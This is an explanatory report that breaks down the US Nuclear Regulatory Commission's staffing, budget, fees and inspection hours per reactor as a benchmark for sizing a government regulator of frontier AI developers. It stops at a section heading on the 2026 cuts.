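# Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff per reactor as a benchmark for overseeing frontier AI developers

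## What the NRC does and what staff per reactor measures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants and many other civilian uses of radioactive material. For decades it employed roughly 3,000 people while about a hundred power reactors were running, or about 30 people per reactor. That ratio can serve as a benchmark for estimating how many people a government would need to oversee the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

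The figure of 3,000 staff is now too high, though it still serves for illustration. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests the equivalent of 2,606 full-time staff for the year that began on 1 October 2026, 18.2 per cent below the 2018 level. That puts the 2018 level at nearly 3,200, so 3,000 was a fair round number then. The larger problem is that many of the staff counted do work that has little to do with any particular reactor.

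### Why Congress created a separate regulator

Nuclear regulation began with the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress established in 1946. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and, according to the NRC's *History*, gave the Commission the job of both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* states that the Commission also developed and produced nuclear weapons. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the Commission's rules were too weak on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. They saw a conflict of interest in its double mandate, according to an NRC summary of the agency's first 50 years. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that different agencies should handle promotion and regulation.

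President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act split the Atomic Energy Commission in two, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 and took over the Commission's regulatory work. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of its other work, then merged into the new Department of Energy in 1977. Up to five commissioners run the NRC, each nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate for a five-year term.

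Because of the split, the NRC's staff total covers a regulator and leaves out the people whose job is to develop nuclear technology. That separation became slightly less clear in January 2025, when the commissioners rewrote the agency's mission in response to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors. The mission now includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

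### Five kinds of work

NRC staff write the regulations that every plant must meet and the guidance on how to meet them. They also work with industry standards bodies so that a regulation can refer to an engineering standard instead of restating it. Writing a rule for pressure vessels takes about as much effort for ten reactors as for a hundred.

Licensing depends more on the number of plants. A company needs a licence to operate a reactor, and it needs the NRC's approval to change the licence's terms, run the reactor at higher power or extend its life. The NRC forecasts 522 licence amendments and exemptions at operating reactors in fiscal 2027, on top of renewals and power increases. It also examines and licenses the people who operate the reactors.

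Inspectors then check whether the company follows its licence and the rules. Some, called resident inspectors, work full time at one plant. The NRC combines their findings with performance data that the companies report and sorts the reactors into five categories, the worst of which requires a shutdown. Nuclear Engineering International reported that, for 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the best category and the other five were in the second. To enforce the rules, staff follow up allegations, investigate wrongdoing and impose sanctions. They also oversee security, since a plant must be able to defend itself against a set of hypothetical attacks that the NRC defines and keeps under review.

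The NRC needs its own research arm because it could not judge companies' analyses well if it had nothing else to go on. The research staff study earthquakes, fire, ageing materials, digital controls and human error, and they maintain computer models of how a severe accident would unfold.

The remaining kind of work is incident response. The NRC runs an operations centre at its headquarters around the clock, backed by centres in its regions. Officers there monitor incidents and how the companies are responding, and coordinate the agency's own response.

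The NRC groups these activities somewhat differently. Its page *How We Regulate* lists incident response under oversight and gives "operational experience" its own heading. Operational experience covers the daily review of accidents and other reportable events, and the search for safety problems that affect more than one facility. The page also includes hearings, in which people affected by a licensing or enforcement decision can raise their concerns in a legal setting.

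NRC staff do not run reactors. *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC prepared for the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, restates the principle that the primary responsibility for safety rests with the licence holder. Staff per reactor therefore counts only the outside checkers. It excludes the engineers, operators and safety managers the companies employ, and a regulator of the same size would have a very different job if the companies employed fewer or less capable people in those roles.

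### What else the NRC regulates

A power reactor makes heat to generate electricity. The NRC's *Operating Nuclear Power Reactors (by Location or Name)* distinguishes it from the reactors that universities, laboratories and manufacturers use for research, training, testing and producing radioactive isotopes. The NRC also oversees these smaller facilities. Its budget for "operating reactors" covers 95 power reactors and 29 of the smaller facilities, so the staff counted under that budget include a small number who work on the smaller facilities.

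Much of the agency's other work does not involve operating reactors. Hospitals, factories and universities use radioactive materials under licence, and the NRC expects about 1,380 licensing actions and 434 routine inspections for these users in fiscal 2027. It oversees ten major fuel-cycle plants, which convert uranium, enrich it or make it into fuel. It regulates the storage and transport of spent fuel, the clean-up of old uranium mills and the dismantling of 19 closed power reactors. It also licenses exports and imports of nuclear equipment and materials.

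The materials and waste programmes account for 419 of the 2,606 full-time equivalents in the request, or about one in six, before adding their share of the agency's overhead. Dividing the total by the number of power reactors therefore counts these staff as reactor staff, including those who inspect cancer clinics.

The NRC total understates the public workforce that regulates radioactive materials in the United States, because forty states have agreements with the NRC to regulate certain materials themselves, with their own employees. This hardly matters for reactors, which the NRC regulates itself.

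### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Headcount is the number of people an agency employs on a given date. Federal budgets use a different unit, the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year. The definition comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency budgets. Under OMB's *Section 85—Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), an agency adds up the regular hours of all its employees and divides by the number of paid hours in the year:

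FTE = total regular hours ÷ paid hours in one full-time year

To calculate full-time equivalents (FTEs) for fiscal 2025 to 2027, agencies divide hours worked by 2,088, which is 261 weekdays of eight hours. They may instead add up the hours from 26 two-week pay periods and divide by 2,080, which gives nearly the same answer. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources*, ten employees who each work 20 hours a week count as ten in headcount and five in FTEs.

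A count of full-time equivalents (FTEs) includes paid leave but not overtime. One FTE is therefore a year of paid time and yields well under 2,080 hours of work on the job, which is why OMB tells agencies to subtract leave and training when they convert a workload into the staff it requires. Converting inspection hours into a number of inspectors requires the same correction.

FTE and headcount also differ when an agency is growing or shrinking. In fiscal 2025 the NRC hired 105 people and lost 335. Someone who left halfway through the year still counted as half an FTE but was not in the year-end headcount, so the NRC's 2,809 FTE for that year was probably higher than its headcount at the end of it. That figure is the actual FTE. The enacted budget had provided for 2,921, so a ratio based on the budget would have been 4 per cent too high even with the right number of reactors.

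Neither measure includes contractors. The NRC's dollar figures cover both salaries and contract support, but its FTE figures cover only employees, and for some tasks the difference is large. For example, the agency requests $1.96 million and one FTE to maintain the national database that tracks materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and staff per reactor would count that work as one person.

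### Reactor, site and licensee

Staff per reactor divides by the number of reactors, rather than sites or licensees. A reactor, or unit, here means one licensed power reactor. A site is one plant location, which may have several reactors. A licensee is the company that holds the operating licence, often for plants in several states.

Constellation, the company with the most reactors in the country, shows how much these counts can differ. It operates 21 of the 94 reactors on the NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units*, last updated in February 2025. Each reactor has its own licence, even where two stand side by side. An NRC appendix gives separate licence numbers for units 1 and 2 at Braidwood in Illinois, for example, with expiry dates 14 months apart. The 21 reactors belong to 12 plants, or arguably 11 sites, because FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point share a location on Lake Ontario.

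At the old ratio of 30 staff per reactor, Constellation's share of the NRC would be 21 × 30, or 630 people. This is an accounting share, since the NRC has no team of 630 assigned to the company and the 30 includes everyone from rule-writers to payroll clerks. Three quite different ratios can be calculated from the same 630 people.

| What counts as one facility | Number at Constellation | NRC staff for each |
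|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 21 | 30 |
| Site | 12 | 52.5 |
| Licensee | 1 | 630 |

Wolf Creek in Kansas is at the other extreme. One operating company runs one reactor on one site, so all three ratios are 30. If Constellation bought Wolf Creek, the national average of NRC staff per licensee would rise even if no inspector changed jobs. The per-licensee figure depends heavily on who owns which plants, so it is a poor guide to how much work a plant creates for its regulator. The per-site figure has a milder form of this problem because it depends on how many reactors share a site.

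The NRC itself mostly counts by reactor. It recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it estimates an annual fee of about $5.2 million for each operating power reactor in fiscal 2027. The NRC's request labels this figure the "annual fee per licensee", although it calculates the fee by dividing by 95 reactors. At that rate, Constellation would owe about $109 million a year for its 21 reactors.

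The reactor count is 94 or 95, depending on whether it includes Palisades in Michigan, which returned to operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted when Nuclear Engineering International reported on that year's performance letters. Including it changes the ratio of staff to reactors by about 1 per cent. Counting by licensee instead of by reactor matters far more, changing the ratio for Constellation by a factor of 21.

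### Why anyone would apply the ratio to AI

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. General-purpose models can handle a wide range of tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. The definition excludes companies that build only specialized models, such as chess programs or weather models, and companies that build products on models that others trained. The cutoff is vague and changes over time, so a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

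Frontier AI development partly resembles nuclear power. In both, a few companies run operations that could seriously harm people who have no part in them, and outsiders cannot judge the danger without specialist knowledge and inside access. With AI, even the developers cannot fully explain why a model behaves as it does. A government overseeing these developers would have to decide how many people to hire, and there is no agreed figure. The NRC offers a real staffing figure from an agency that has regulated a small number of complicated facilities for half a century, and it publishes what its staff do in enough detail for outsiders to break down the total.

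The figure of 30 staff per reactor resulted from decades of budgets, accidents, fees and political pressure. Nobody calculated it as the right number, and it could have been too high or too low even for nuclear power. Using it as a benchmark for AI assumes that the NRC's staffing was roughly adequate and that overseeing AI developers is enough like overseeing reactors for the same ratio to be adequate.

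Applying the ratio to AI also requires choosing a unit to replace the reactor. A frontier developer may train several models, run them in many data centres and answer for all of them as one company. If the unit is the company, it is more like Constellation, which operates many reactors, than like a single reactor such as Braidwood 1. If the unit is the model, the count rises every few months and falls as the company retires old versions, whereas reactor licences run for decades. Data centres stay in one place, as reactors do, but the same model can run in dozens of them, and a fault in the model would be present in every one.

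## How many NRC staff there are for each reactor

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave the NRC a budget for 2,802 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the agency oversaw 95 power reactors. That is 29.5 budgeted FTEs per reactor, close to the old ratio of 30. But the NRC employed fewer people than its budget allowed, and only about half of the budgeted FTEs were for operating reactors.

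The 95 are the reactors in the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's programme for inspecting operating plants and rating their performance. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 counts 20 under the regional office in Pennsylvania, 35 under Atlanta, 22 under Illinois and 18 under Texas. The NRC assumes the same 95 in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which divides the agency's staff like this:

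| Budget line | FTEs, 2026 budget | For each reactor | FTEs, 2027 request | For each reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | 1,380 | 14.5 | 1,276 | 13.4 |
| New reactors | 317 | 3.3 | 306 | 3.2 |
| Materials and waste | 463 | 4.9 | 419 | 4.4 |
| Corporate support | 574 | 6.0 | 542 | 5.7 |
| Inspector general | 68 | 0.7 | 63 | 0.7 |
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 29.5 | 2,606 | 27.4 |

(Because of rounding, the figures for each reactor may not add up exactly.)

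Two of these lines have little to do with the 95 reactors. Staff in the new-reactors line review designs, sites and construction plans for plants not yet running. If more companies applied to build reactors, this line would probably grow and raise the agency-wide ratio, even if nothing changed at the existing plants. The materials and waste staff could likewise grow or shrink with the number of licensed hospitals and fuel plants.

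The inspector general's staff audit and investigate the NRC itself. They also audit and investigate a separate agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but spend less than a tenth of their budget on it.

The operating-reactor line most closely matches the reactors in the denominator, but it also includes some other work. The 2027 request sets aside 30 FTEs for the 29 research, test and isotope-producing facilities. Excluding those FTEs lowers the 2027 ratio from 13.4 to 13.1, too small a change to matter for most purposes.

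The ratio is also nearly the same whether it is calculated from the NRC's budget request or from the budget that Congress passed. The agency requested 2,792 FTEs for fiscal 2026, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification Summary* (2025), and Congress funded ten more, which raises the ratio by 0.1.

Counting by site instead of by reactor changes the ratio much more. The NRC publishes its total staff effort on inspections and the average per operating site, and dividing the total by the average gives 55 sites. On that basis, the agency had 51 budgeted FTEs per site, 25 of them in the budget line for operating reactors.

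### What the operating-reactor staff do

The NRC splits the operating-reactor line further, by type of work:

| Type of work | FTEs, 2026 budget | For each reactor | FTEs, 2027 request | For each reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 485 | 5.1 | 445 | 4.7 |
| Licensing | 325 | 3.4 | 303 | 3.2 |
| Mission support and supervisors | 314 | 3.3 | 283 | 3.0 |
| Research | 99 | 1.0 | 88 | 0.9 |
| Event response | 51 | 0.5 | 54 | 0.6 |
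| Training | 46 | 0.5 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Rulemaking | 30 | 0.3 | 26 | 0.3 |
| International work and other | 31 | 0.3 | 29 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,380 | 14.5 | 1,276 | 13.4 |

Oversight is the largest item, at about five FTEs for each reactor, but not all of them are inspectors. For 2027 the NRC assigns 280 FTEs, or 2.9 for each reactor, to inspecting power reactors and assessing their performance. That is roughly a tenth of the agency's total of about 30 FTEs for each reactor.

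Licensing comes next, at a little over three FTEs for each reactor. The 2027 request includes 40 FTEs just for examining reactor operators, more than the 26 for writing the rules that all the plants must follow.

The 2027 request cuts the operating-reactor line by 104 FTEs: 40 from oversight, 31 from mission support and supervisors, 22 from licensing and 11 from research. The NRC attributes the oversight cut to leaner inspections under the ADVANCE Act, and most of the licensing cut to a smaller expected workload and faster reviews. These efficiencies are forecasts, so the lower ratio for 2027 isn't evidence that 13.4 FTEs per reactor will be enough.

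### Sharing out the overhead

Counting only the staff in the operating-reactor line understates how many people it takes to oversee the reactors, because those staff also need computers, offices, lawyers and a payroll. The NRC pays for these under corporate support, which in the 2026 budget consists of 166 FTEs for information technology, 128 for policy support, 91 for financial management, 73 for administrative services, 46 for personnel, 44 for purchasing and 26 for outreach and training.

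One could leave all 574 out, which gives 14.5 FTEs for each reactor, or charge all of them to the operating reactors, which gives 20.6. Neither is fair, since the staff who license cancer clinics use the same computers and payroll. The obvious compromise is to divide the overhead in proportion to the number of staff in each programme. Operating reactors have 1,380 of the 2,160 programme staff, or 64 per cent:

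Share of corporate support = 574 × 1,380 ÷ (1,380 + 317 + 463) = 367

Staff for each reactor = (1,380 + 367) ÷ 95 = 18.4

The NRC appears to use the same method. An appendix to its budget gives the "full cost" of each programme, including 367 corporate-support FTEs assigned to operating reactors, for a total of 1,747. The equivalent total in the 2027 request is 1,622, or 17.1 per reactor. The appendix excludes the inspector general's office, and adding a proportional share of it would raise the 2026 figure to 18.8 per reactor.

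A proportional split works well for personnel and information technology, where the work depends mostly on the number of employees. It works less well for policy support, which includes the commissioners' offices, legal advice and dealings with Congress, because the NRC would still need most of that if half the reactors closed. The figure of 18.4 staff per reactor is therefore a reasonable average but a poor guide to how many posts the NRC would lose if a reactor closed.

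The operating-reactor line also includes overhead. Mission support and supervisors account for 314 of its FTEs and training for another 46. If these count as support too, about 10.7 of the 18.4 FTEs for each reactor do the technical work, and the other 7.7 manage, train or support them. The boundary is blurry, since a supervisor who checks an inspector's findings is arguably doing technical work. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the number of technical experts an oversight body needs as its total staff.

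### Budgeted posts and people at work

A budgeted FTE is permission and money to employ someone, so the NRC can use fewer FTEs than its budget provides. In its report for April to June 2026, the NRC projected that it would use 2,452.6 FTEs over the full year, 349 fewer than budgeted. That is 25.8 for each reactor instead of 29.5. The gap in 2025 was 112 FTEs.

The shortfall grew because people left faster than the agency replaced them. From October 2025 to June 2026, the NRC hired 72 people and lost 357. According to *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the NRC lost about 500 staff on net from July 2024 through June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. That is about five people per reactor in two years.

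An annual total hides some of this decline, so the NRC's figures for shorter periods give a better idea of how many people were at work by the spring. Between 22 March and 27 June 2026 the agency used 627.2 FTEs. Those 14 weeks contain seven of the year's 26 pay periods, so the annual rate was:

627.2 × 26 ÷ 7 = 2,330 FTEs, or 24.5 for each reactor

The headcount was probably somewhat higher because some staff work part-time. The NRC's projection for the full year looks slightly high. It requires 663 FTEs in the final quarter, more than the agency had in the preceding 14 weeks. At the spring rate, the year would have ended near 2,417 FTEs, or 25.4 for each reactor. The projection gives a similar ratio, so "about 25" is a fair summary of both.

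The 2027 request would cut budgeted FTEs by 7 per cent, from 2,802 to 2,606, but the NRC would still have to add about 276 FTEs to its spring 2026 level to reach that number. If it can't hire that many, the ratio of staff to reactors in 2027 will again be lower than the budget implies.

The NRC reports that its operating-reactor budget line used 1,453 FTEs in 2025, or 15.3 for each reactor. That was 3 per cent below budget, compared with 4 per cent for the whole agency. The quarterly report for 2026 breaks down use only by office, so the figure for operating reactors has to be estimated. If the 2026 shortfall was spread evenly across budget lines, the operating-reactor line used about 1,208 FTEs, which is 12.7 for each reactor, or 16.1 with its share of corporate support. This assumption is rough but not unreasonable. At the rate of late April and early May, the whole agency and the research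 office were each 17 per cent below budget, the four regional offices were 16 per cent below, and the office that licenses reactors was 10 per cent below.

The 2026 budget gave the regional offices, which carry out the inspections, 672 FTEs, or 7.1 per reactor. At the rate of late April and early May, they were using about 566, or 6.0 per reactor. The budgeted ratio ranged from 5.5 in the Atlanta region to 9.0 in the Texas region. Some of this variation may have nothing to do with reactors, since the regional offices also deal with fuel plants and users of radioactive materials. Even so, the NRC clearly doesn't apply the same ratio everywhere.

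### Dollars for each reactor

Budget per reactor is a fuller measure than staff per reactor because it includes contractors, rent, equipment and travel. The NRC's 2026 budget was $971.5 million, or $10.2 million per reactor. The budget line for operating reactors was $411.6 million, or $4.3 million per reactor. Including its share of corporate support, that line was $609.0 million, or $6.4 million per reactor. In the 2027 request, the three per-reactor figures fall to $9.4 million, $3.9 million and $5.8 million.

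The inspector general's budget lists pay separately, which gives a way to estimate how much of the NRC's budget goes to employees. In 2026 it set aside $16.1 million in salaries and benefits for 68 FTEs, or about $237,000 each. If the average is similar across the rest of the agency, pay and benefits come to roughly $664 million. That leaves $307 million, nearly a third of the budget, for everything else. Staff ratios leave out this spending, which is more than $3 million per reactor.

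How much a staff count misses varies with the type of work. Reactor licensing costs about $246,000 per FTE, which leaves little room for anything beyond pay. Research costs about $431,000 per FTE, which suggests that outside contractors do much of it. A body that copied the NRC's one research FTE per reactor but had no contract budget would get much less research done than the NRC does.

Corporate support, the NRC's overhead, accounts for 20 per cent of the FTEs in the 2026 budget but 32 per cent of the money, mainly because of information technology, buildings and services. The ADVANCE Act caps corporate support at 30 per cent of the budget. The NRC says its 2027 request is exactly at the cap. Dividing corporate support by the total request gives 32 per cent, but the law excludes the cost of the commissioners' offices and of some headquarters space that the NRC does not occupy.

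These figures are all budgets, not final spending. Including money carried over from earlier years, the NRC had $1,000.9 million available in fiscal year 2026, or $10.5 million for each reactor. By the end of June, three quarters of the way through the fiscal year, it had committed 65 per cent of that and spent 52 per cent. Actual spending for each reactor could therefore be well below $10.2 million.

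### Who pays

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires the NRC to recover approximately its whole budget, apart from the cost of certain activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. The excluded activities include some international work, preparation for advanced reactors, and support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves. In 2026 the excluded costs were $152.6 million, and the companies had to pay the remaining $818.9 million, or 84 per cent of the budget.

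The NRC collects this money through hourly charges and annual fees. Hourly charges apply to work for a particular company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. They bring in about a quarter of the total. Annual fees cover the rest, including research, rulemaking and other work that benefits no single company. For power reactors, the NRC takes the full cost it assigns to them as a group, subtracts the hourly charges it expects to collect, makes some small adjustments and divides by the number of reactors. Its estimate for 2026 was:

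($697.1 million − $174.3 million + $4.7 million) ÷ 95 = $5.55 million

Every reactor owes the same annual fee, whatever its size or safety record. A plant with safety problems pays more only because it needs more inspections, which the NRC bills by the hour. The annual fee also depends on the number of reactors. If one closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, each of the remaining 94 would owe about $59,000 more.

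As far as practicable, such increases may not raise the fee above its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which the NRC puts at $6.69 million. The estimated fee was $1.1 million below that limit for 2026 and is $1.5 million below it for 2027.

Hourly charges, excluding those for applications to build new plants, add an average of about $1.7 million per reactor, so the owner of an average reactor pays about $7.3 million a year. This is more than the $6.4 million full cost of the operating-reactor line. The NRC puts much of its new-reactor work in the same fee group, so the owners of existing plants probably pay for part of it.

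The hourly charge covers much more than the salary of the person doing the work. For 2027 the NRC budgets $84.2 million and 313 FTEs for reviewing applications and other work that companies request. It expects to charge companies $159.4 million for this work, nearly twice as much, because the charge includes a share of overhead. That comes to about $509,000 for each FTE, or roughly $245 for each of the 2,080 paid hours in a year. The invoiced rate has to be higher because paid hours include holidays, which the NRC can't bill to applicants. Companies applying to build advanced reactors pay a reduced rate that leaves out some of the overhead.

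A single review can cost several million dollars at these rates. For example, the NRC projects that the application to extend the licences of the two St. Lucie reactors in Florida will cost $5.0 million for the safety review and $1.4 million for the environmental review. Since 1 October 2026 the NRC has set fixed caps on the fees for this kind of work, in response to an executive order of May 2025. The caps make a company's bill more predictable but don't reduce the hours that a difficult review takes, so the NRC will have to find the money elsewhere if a review runs over its cap.

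The NRC's fees depend on its costs, so the industry has a direct financial interest in how many people regulate it. One extra employee for every reactor, at $237,000 each for pay and benefits, would cost $22.5 million a year before overhead.

### Which ratio to use

The right ratio depends on what the new oversight body would have to provide for itself. The figures for staff in use are for 2026, and those below the first row are based on the assumption that the shortfall was spread evenly across the agency.

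| Question | Staff to count | FTEs for each reactor, budgeted | FTEs for each reactor, in use | Budget for each reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the NRC compared with the reactor fleet? | Everyone | 29.5 | 25.8 | $10.2 million |
| How many people would a stand-alone agency need to oversee running reactors? | Operating-reactor line and its share of corporate support | 18.4 | 16.1 | $6.4 million |
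| How many would an existing department add, if it already had the overhead? | Operating-reactor line only | 14.5 | 12.7 | $4.3 million |

The figure of 29.5 staff per reactor is the easiest to calculate but the most likely to mislead, because more than a third of those staff work on other things or support people who do. For most comparisons with another industry, 18.4 is a better starting point. A government that put AI oversight inside an existing department could start from 14.5, as long as the department had lawyers, computer specialists and office space to spare. Counting only the people who check the plants gives about three per reactor.

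The budgeted figures better show how many staff Congress and the NRC thought the work required, while the figures for staff in use better show how many the agency managed with. It is too early to conclude from the NRC's experience in 2026 that the lower number is enough. The NRC has long had trouble hiring and keeping enough staff, according to GAO, but the steep net losses began only in fiscal 2025, and the effects of weaker oversight could take much longer to appear.

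These ratios are all averages that spread commissioners, rule-writers and the staff who run computer systems across all the plants, so none of them gives the number of people the NRC would hire if a 96th reactor opened. One more reactor would need its own inspectors and licence reviews but hardly any additional rules, so the NRC would probably add well under 18 people.

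## Resident inspectors and the hours spent at each plant

The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the 1970s, and it would need two more if a 96th reactor opened at a new plant. Specialists from elsewhere in the agency also visit to inspect particular subjects. In 2025, NRC staff spent about 2,900 hours per reactor on inspection and related work. That is roughly a year's work for two people, while the agency as a whole has about 30 people per reactor.

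The 2025 hours describe a programme that the NRC has since cut. A much smaller one took effect on 1 July 2026.

### A resident inspector's routine

Resident inspectors spend much of their time checking the plant's condition. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, describes this work. In the control room, the inspector looks for equipment in an unexpected position, alarms that have stayed on and drifting readings, such as a slowly rising leak rate. The inspector also talks to the operators and checks that the reactor is within its licensed power limit and that the company's risk model for the day matches the equipment actually out of service.

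Residents read the plant's logs several times a week and compare them with what they saw on the control panels. The logs cover equipment under repair, water chemistry, standing orders and temporary workarounds. Residents also attend some of the company's meetings, such as shift handovers and the daily planning meeting, mainly to learn which risky jobs are coming up.

Residents spend the rest of their routine walking around the plant. They concentrate on equipment that matters most for safety and on places they haven't been to recently, including vaults and other areas that open only during a shutdown. They look for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, leaks, fire hazards, signs of tampering and workers who seem too tired to do their jobs. Some observations have fixed thresholds. For example, residents must tell headquarters if more than three gallons of water a day leak between the two sides of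 a steam generator.

Residents don't have to write up this routine checking in their inspection reports. They switch to a formal inspection procedure when they start evaluating a possible problem, or when a single issue will take more than about half an hour. The published reports therefore leave out much of what residents do, including days when they looked around and found nothing wrong.

### Choosing what to inspect and grading the results

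Every plant receives a baseline inspection, in which formal inspections follow a fixed list of procedures. Each procedure sets a minimum and maximum number of samples, which are individual things to check, such as a pump test or the fire protection in one part of the plant. Until July 2025 the NRC expected inspectors to complete an average number of samples, between the minimum and the maximum, but now they normally complete only the minimum.

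Inspectors choose their own samples, and the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) tells them to choose by risk. They start from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how likely different combinations of failures are to damage the reactor core. A valve that appears in many of the dangerous combinations deserves more attention. The manual warns inspectors not to rely on the model's rankings alone, because they can understate the importance of passive components such as pipes and pressure vessels, which have no moving parts and only have to stay intact.

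When inspectors find a problem that is the company's fault, they decide whether it is more than minor. Under criteria the NRC revised in April 2026, a problem generally counts as more than minor only if it had an actual effect. For example, a mistake that caused an unplanned shutdown counts, but one that could make a future shutdown more likely does not. The company still has to correct a minor problem, but the NRC doesn't normally document it as a finding.

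Problems that pass the test become findings, and the NRC gives each one a colour. Green means very low safety significance, white means low, and yellow and red mean anything more serious. A white finding or worse generally leads to a supplemental inspection of the causes. Poor performance data reported by the company can also lead to one. The NRC does more extra inspection as a reactor moves into a worse performance category.

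In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) memorandum of 26 January, the commissioners decided that white findings that the company itself identified no longer count towards a reactor's category, although the NRC still follows them up. The change gives companies less reason to keep quiet about problems they discover, but it also makes the categories a less complete record of what went wrong.

Few reactors currently need much extra inspection. In the first half of 2026, reactors in the best category received an average of 637 hours of direct inspection and those in the second category received 676, only 6 per cent more, according to the NRC. No reactor was in a worse category. The average therefore reflects the inspection needed for an industry in good standing, and a regulator whose companies performed worse would need more inspectors.

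### Access, training and independence

Residents can do this work because federal law guarantees them access to the plant. Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to give residents "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of its regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the plant's access controls. Other inspectors whom the NRC has named as likely to visit have the same right. Employees may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

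The company must also provide an office. The regulation suggests 250 square feet, or about 23 square metres, for a plant with one reactor. The company pays for heating, lighting and cleaning, while the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. An older copy of the regulation, archived on the NRC website, adds that the office must have full access to the plant and give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy". This presumably makes it easier for workers to raise concerns without a manager overhearing.

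New residents qualify in stages. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) includes training courses, an assessment of the trainee's readiness for a site, and a practical examination before a board. A trainee who has finished the first two phases and passed the site assessment can move to a plant as an apprentice. The NRC says apprentices perform a resident's basic tasks independently while they complete their training. An agency that loses an experienced resident therefore can't replace them just by hiring someone, even if it has the money.

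The NRC has traditionally limited resident inspectors to seven years at a plant, because working at one plant for years could make an inspector too sympathetic to its staff. Federal ethics rules also bar NRC employees, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on a list that includes owners of nuclear plants. The posting rules may have changed recently. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-024* (2026) records that the agency rewrote its description of the resident programme in June 2026 to reflect changes in how it staffs sites.

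### What the specialists add

Residents are generalists, so the NRC sends specialists to examine engineering, radiation protection, emergency planning, security and operator training. Until June 2026 most of these specialists worked for the four regional offices. The NRC then merged those offices into other parts of the agency and created an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector.

Engineering inspections took the most effort under the old programme. Over four years, each site received one large inspection by six people and three smaller ones by teams of three. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper by the agency's staff for the commissioners, gives the hours:

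(490 + 3 × 210) ÷ 4 = 280 hours a year

These teams looked for hidden design flaws that a resident would be unlikely to see on a daily walk, such as a calculation that overstates how much cooling a pump can provide. They also brought in people who didn't work alongside the plant's staff every day. Replacing specialists with residents is harder than one might expect from their similar job titles.

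The NRC's specialist inspectors need outside help with some subjects, including cybersecurity. The commissioners have told the staff to assess whether the agency could bring cybersecurity inspection in-house by 2029.

### Two years of work for each reactor

The NRC's report for April to June 2026 lists the hours that staff spent on inspection and related work in 2025. Dividing them by 95 reactors gives:

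| Type of work | Hours in 2025 | For each reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection | 184,433 | 1,941 |
| Plant-specific inspection | 8,416 | 89 |
| Generic safety issues | 15 | Less than 1 |
| Performance assessment | 2,461 | 26 |
| Other activities | 84,145 | 886 |
| Total | 279,469 | 2,942 |

(The rows add up to 279,470, one more than the NRC's total, presumably because of rounding.)

Extra inspections in response to problems at particular plants account for only 3 per cent of the hours. Another 30 per cent goes to "other activities", which the table doesn't define. If much of that time is spent on administration, the total overstates the effort that a company would notice.

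The baseline hours include preparation and write-up, which are not direct inspection under the inspection manual. Under the old programme, a typical site with two reactors was due about 2,012 hours of direct inspection a year. If all 55 sites had received that much, the total would have been about 111,000 hours, or 60 per cent of the baseline hours in the table. That implies about 40 minutes of other work for every hour of direct inspection. The estimate is rough because sites with one or three reactors have different allowances.

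The table probably understates a normal year, because a six-week government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 left some of that year's inspections undone. In the first half of 2026, staff spent 138,895 hours on the same types of work, almost exactly half the 2025 total. But at an annual rate, hours on baseline inspection were down 8 per cent from 2025 and hours on other activities were up 16 per cent.

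Dividing the hours for each reactor by 2,080 paid hours gives 1.4 people, before the correction for time off and training. If those take up a little over a quarter of paid time, about 1,500 hours remain:

2,942 ÷ 1,500 = 2.0 people for each reactor

The whole agency used 29.6 full-time equivalents (FTEs) per reactor in fiscal 2025, and inspection hours account for roughly one-fifteenth of that. The 2027 budget request assigns 2.9 people per reactor to inspecting and assessing power reactors, somewhat more than the inspection hours imply. Some of the difference may be supervisors and programme designers, who wouldn't log their time as inspection hours.

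Two residents at each of 55 sites would be 110 people, or 1.2 for each reactor. At 1,500 hours each, they could supply about 165,000 of the 279,469 hours. The remaining 114,000 or so would require another 76 people, most of whom visit several plants. By this estimate, the residents, whom plant workers see every day, do about 60 per cent of the inspection work.

The number of resident inspectors depends more on the number of sites than on the number of reactors. Wolf Creek and Braidwood each have two resident inspectors, but Wolf Creek has one reactor and Braidwood has two, so Wolf Creek has twice as many inspectors per reactor.

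### The cuts of 2026

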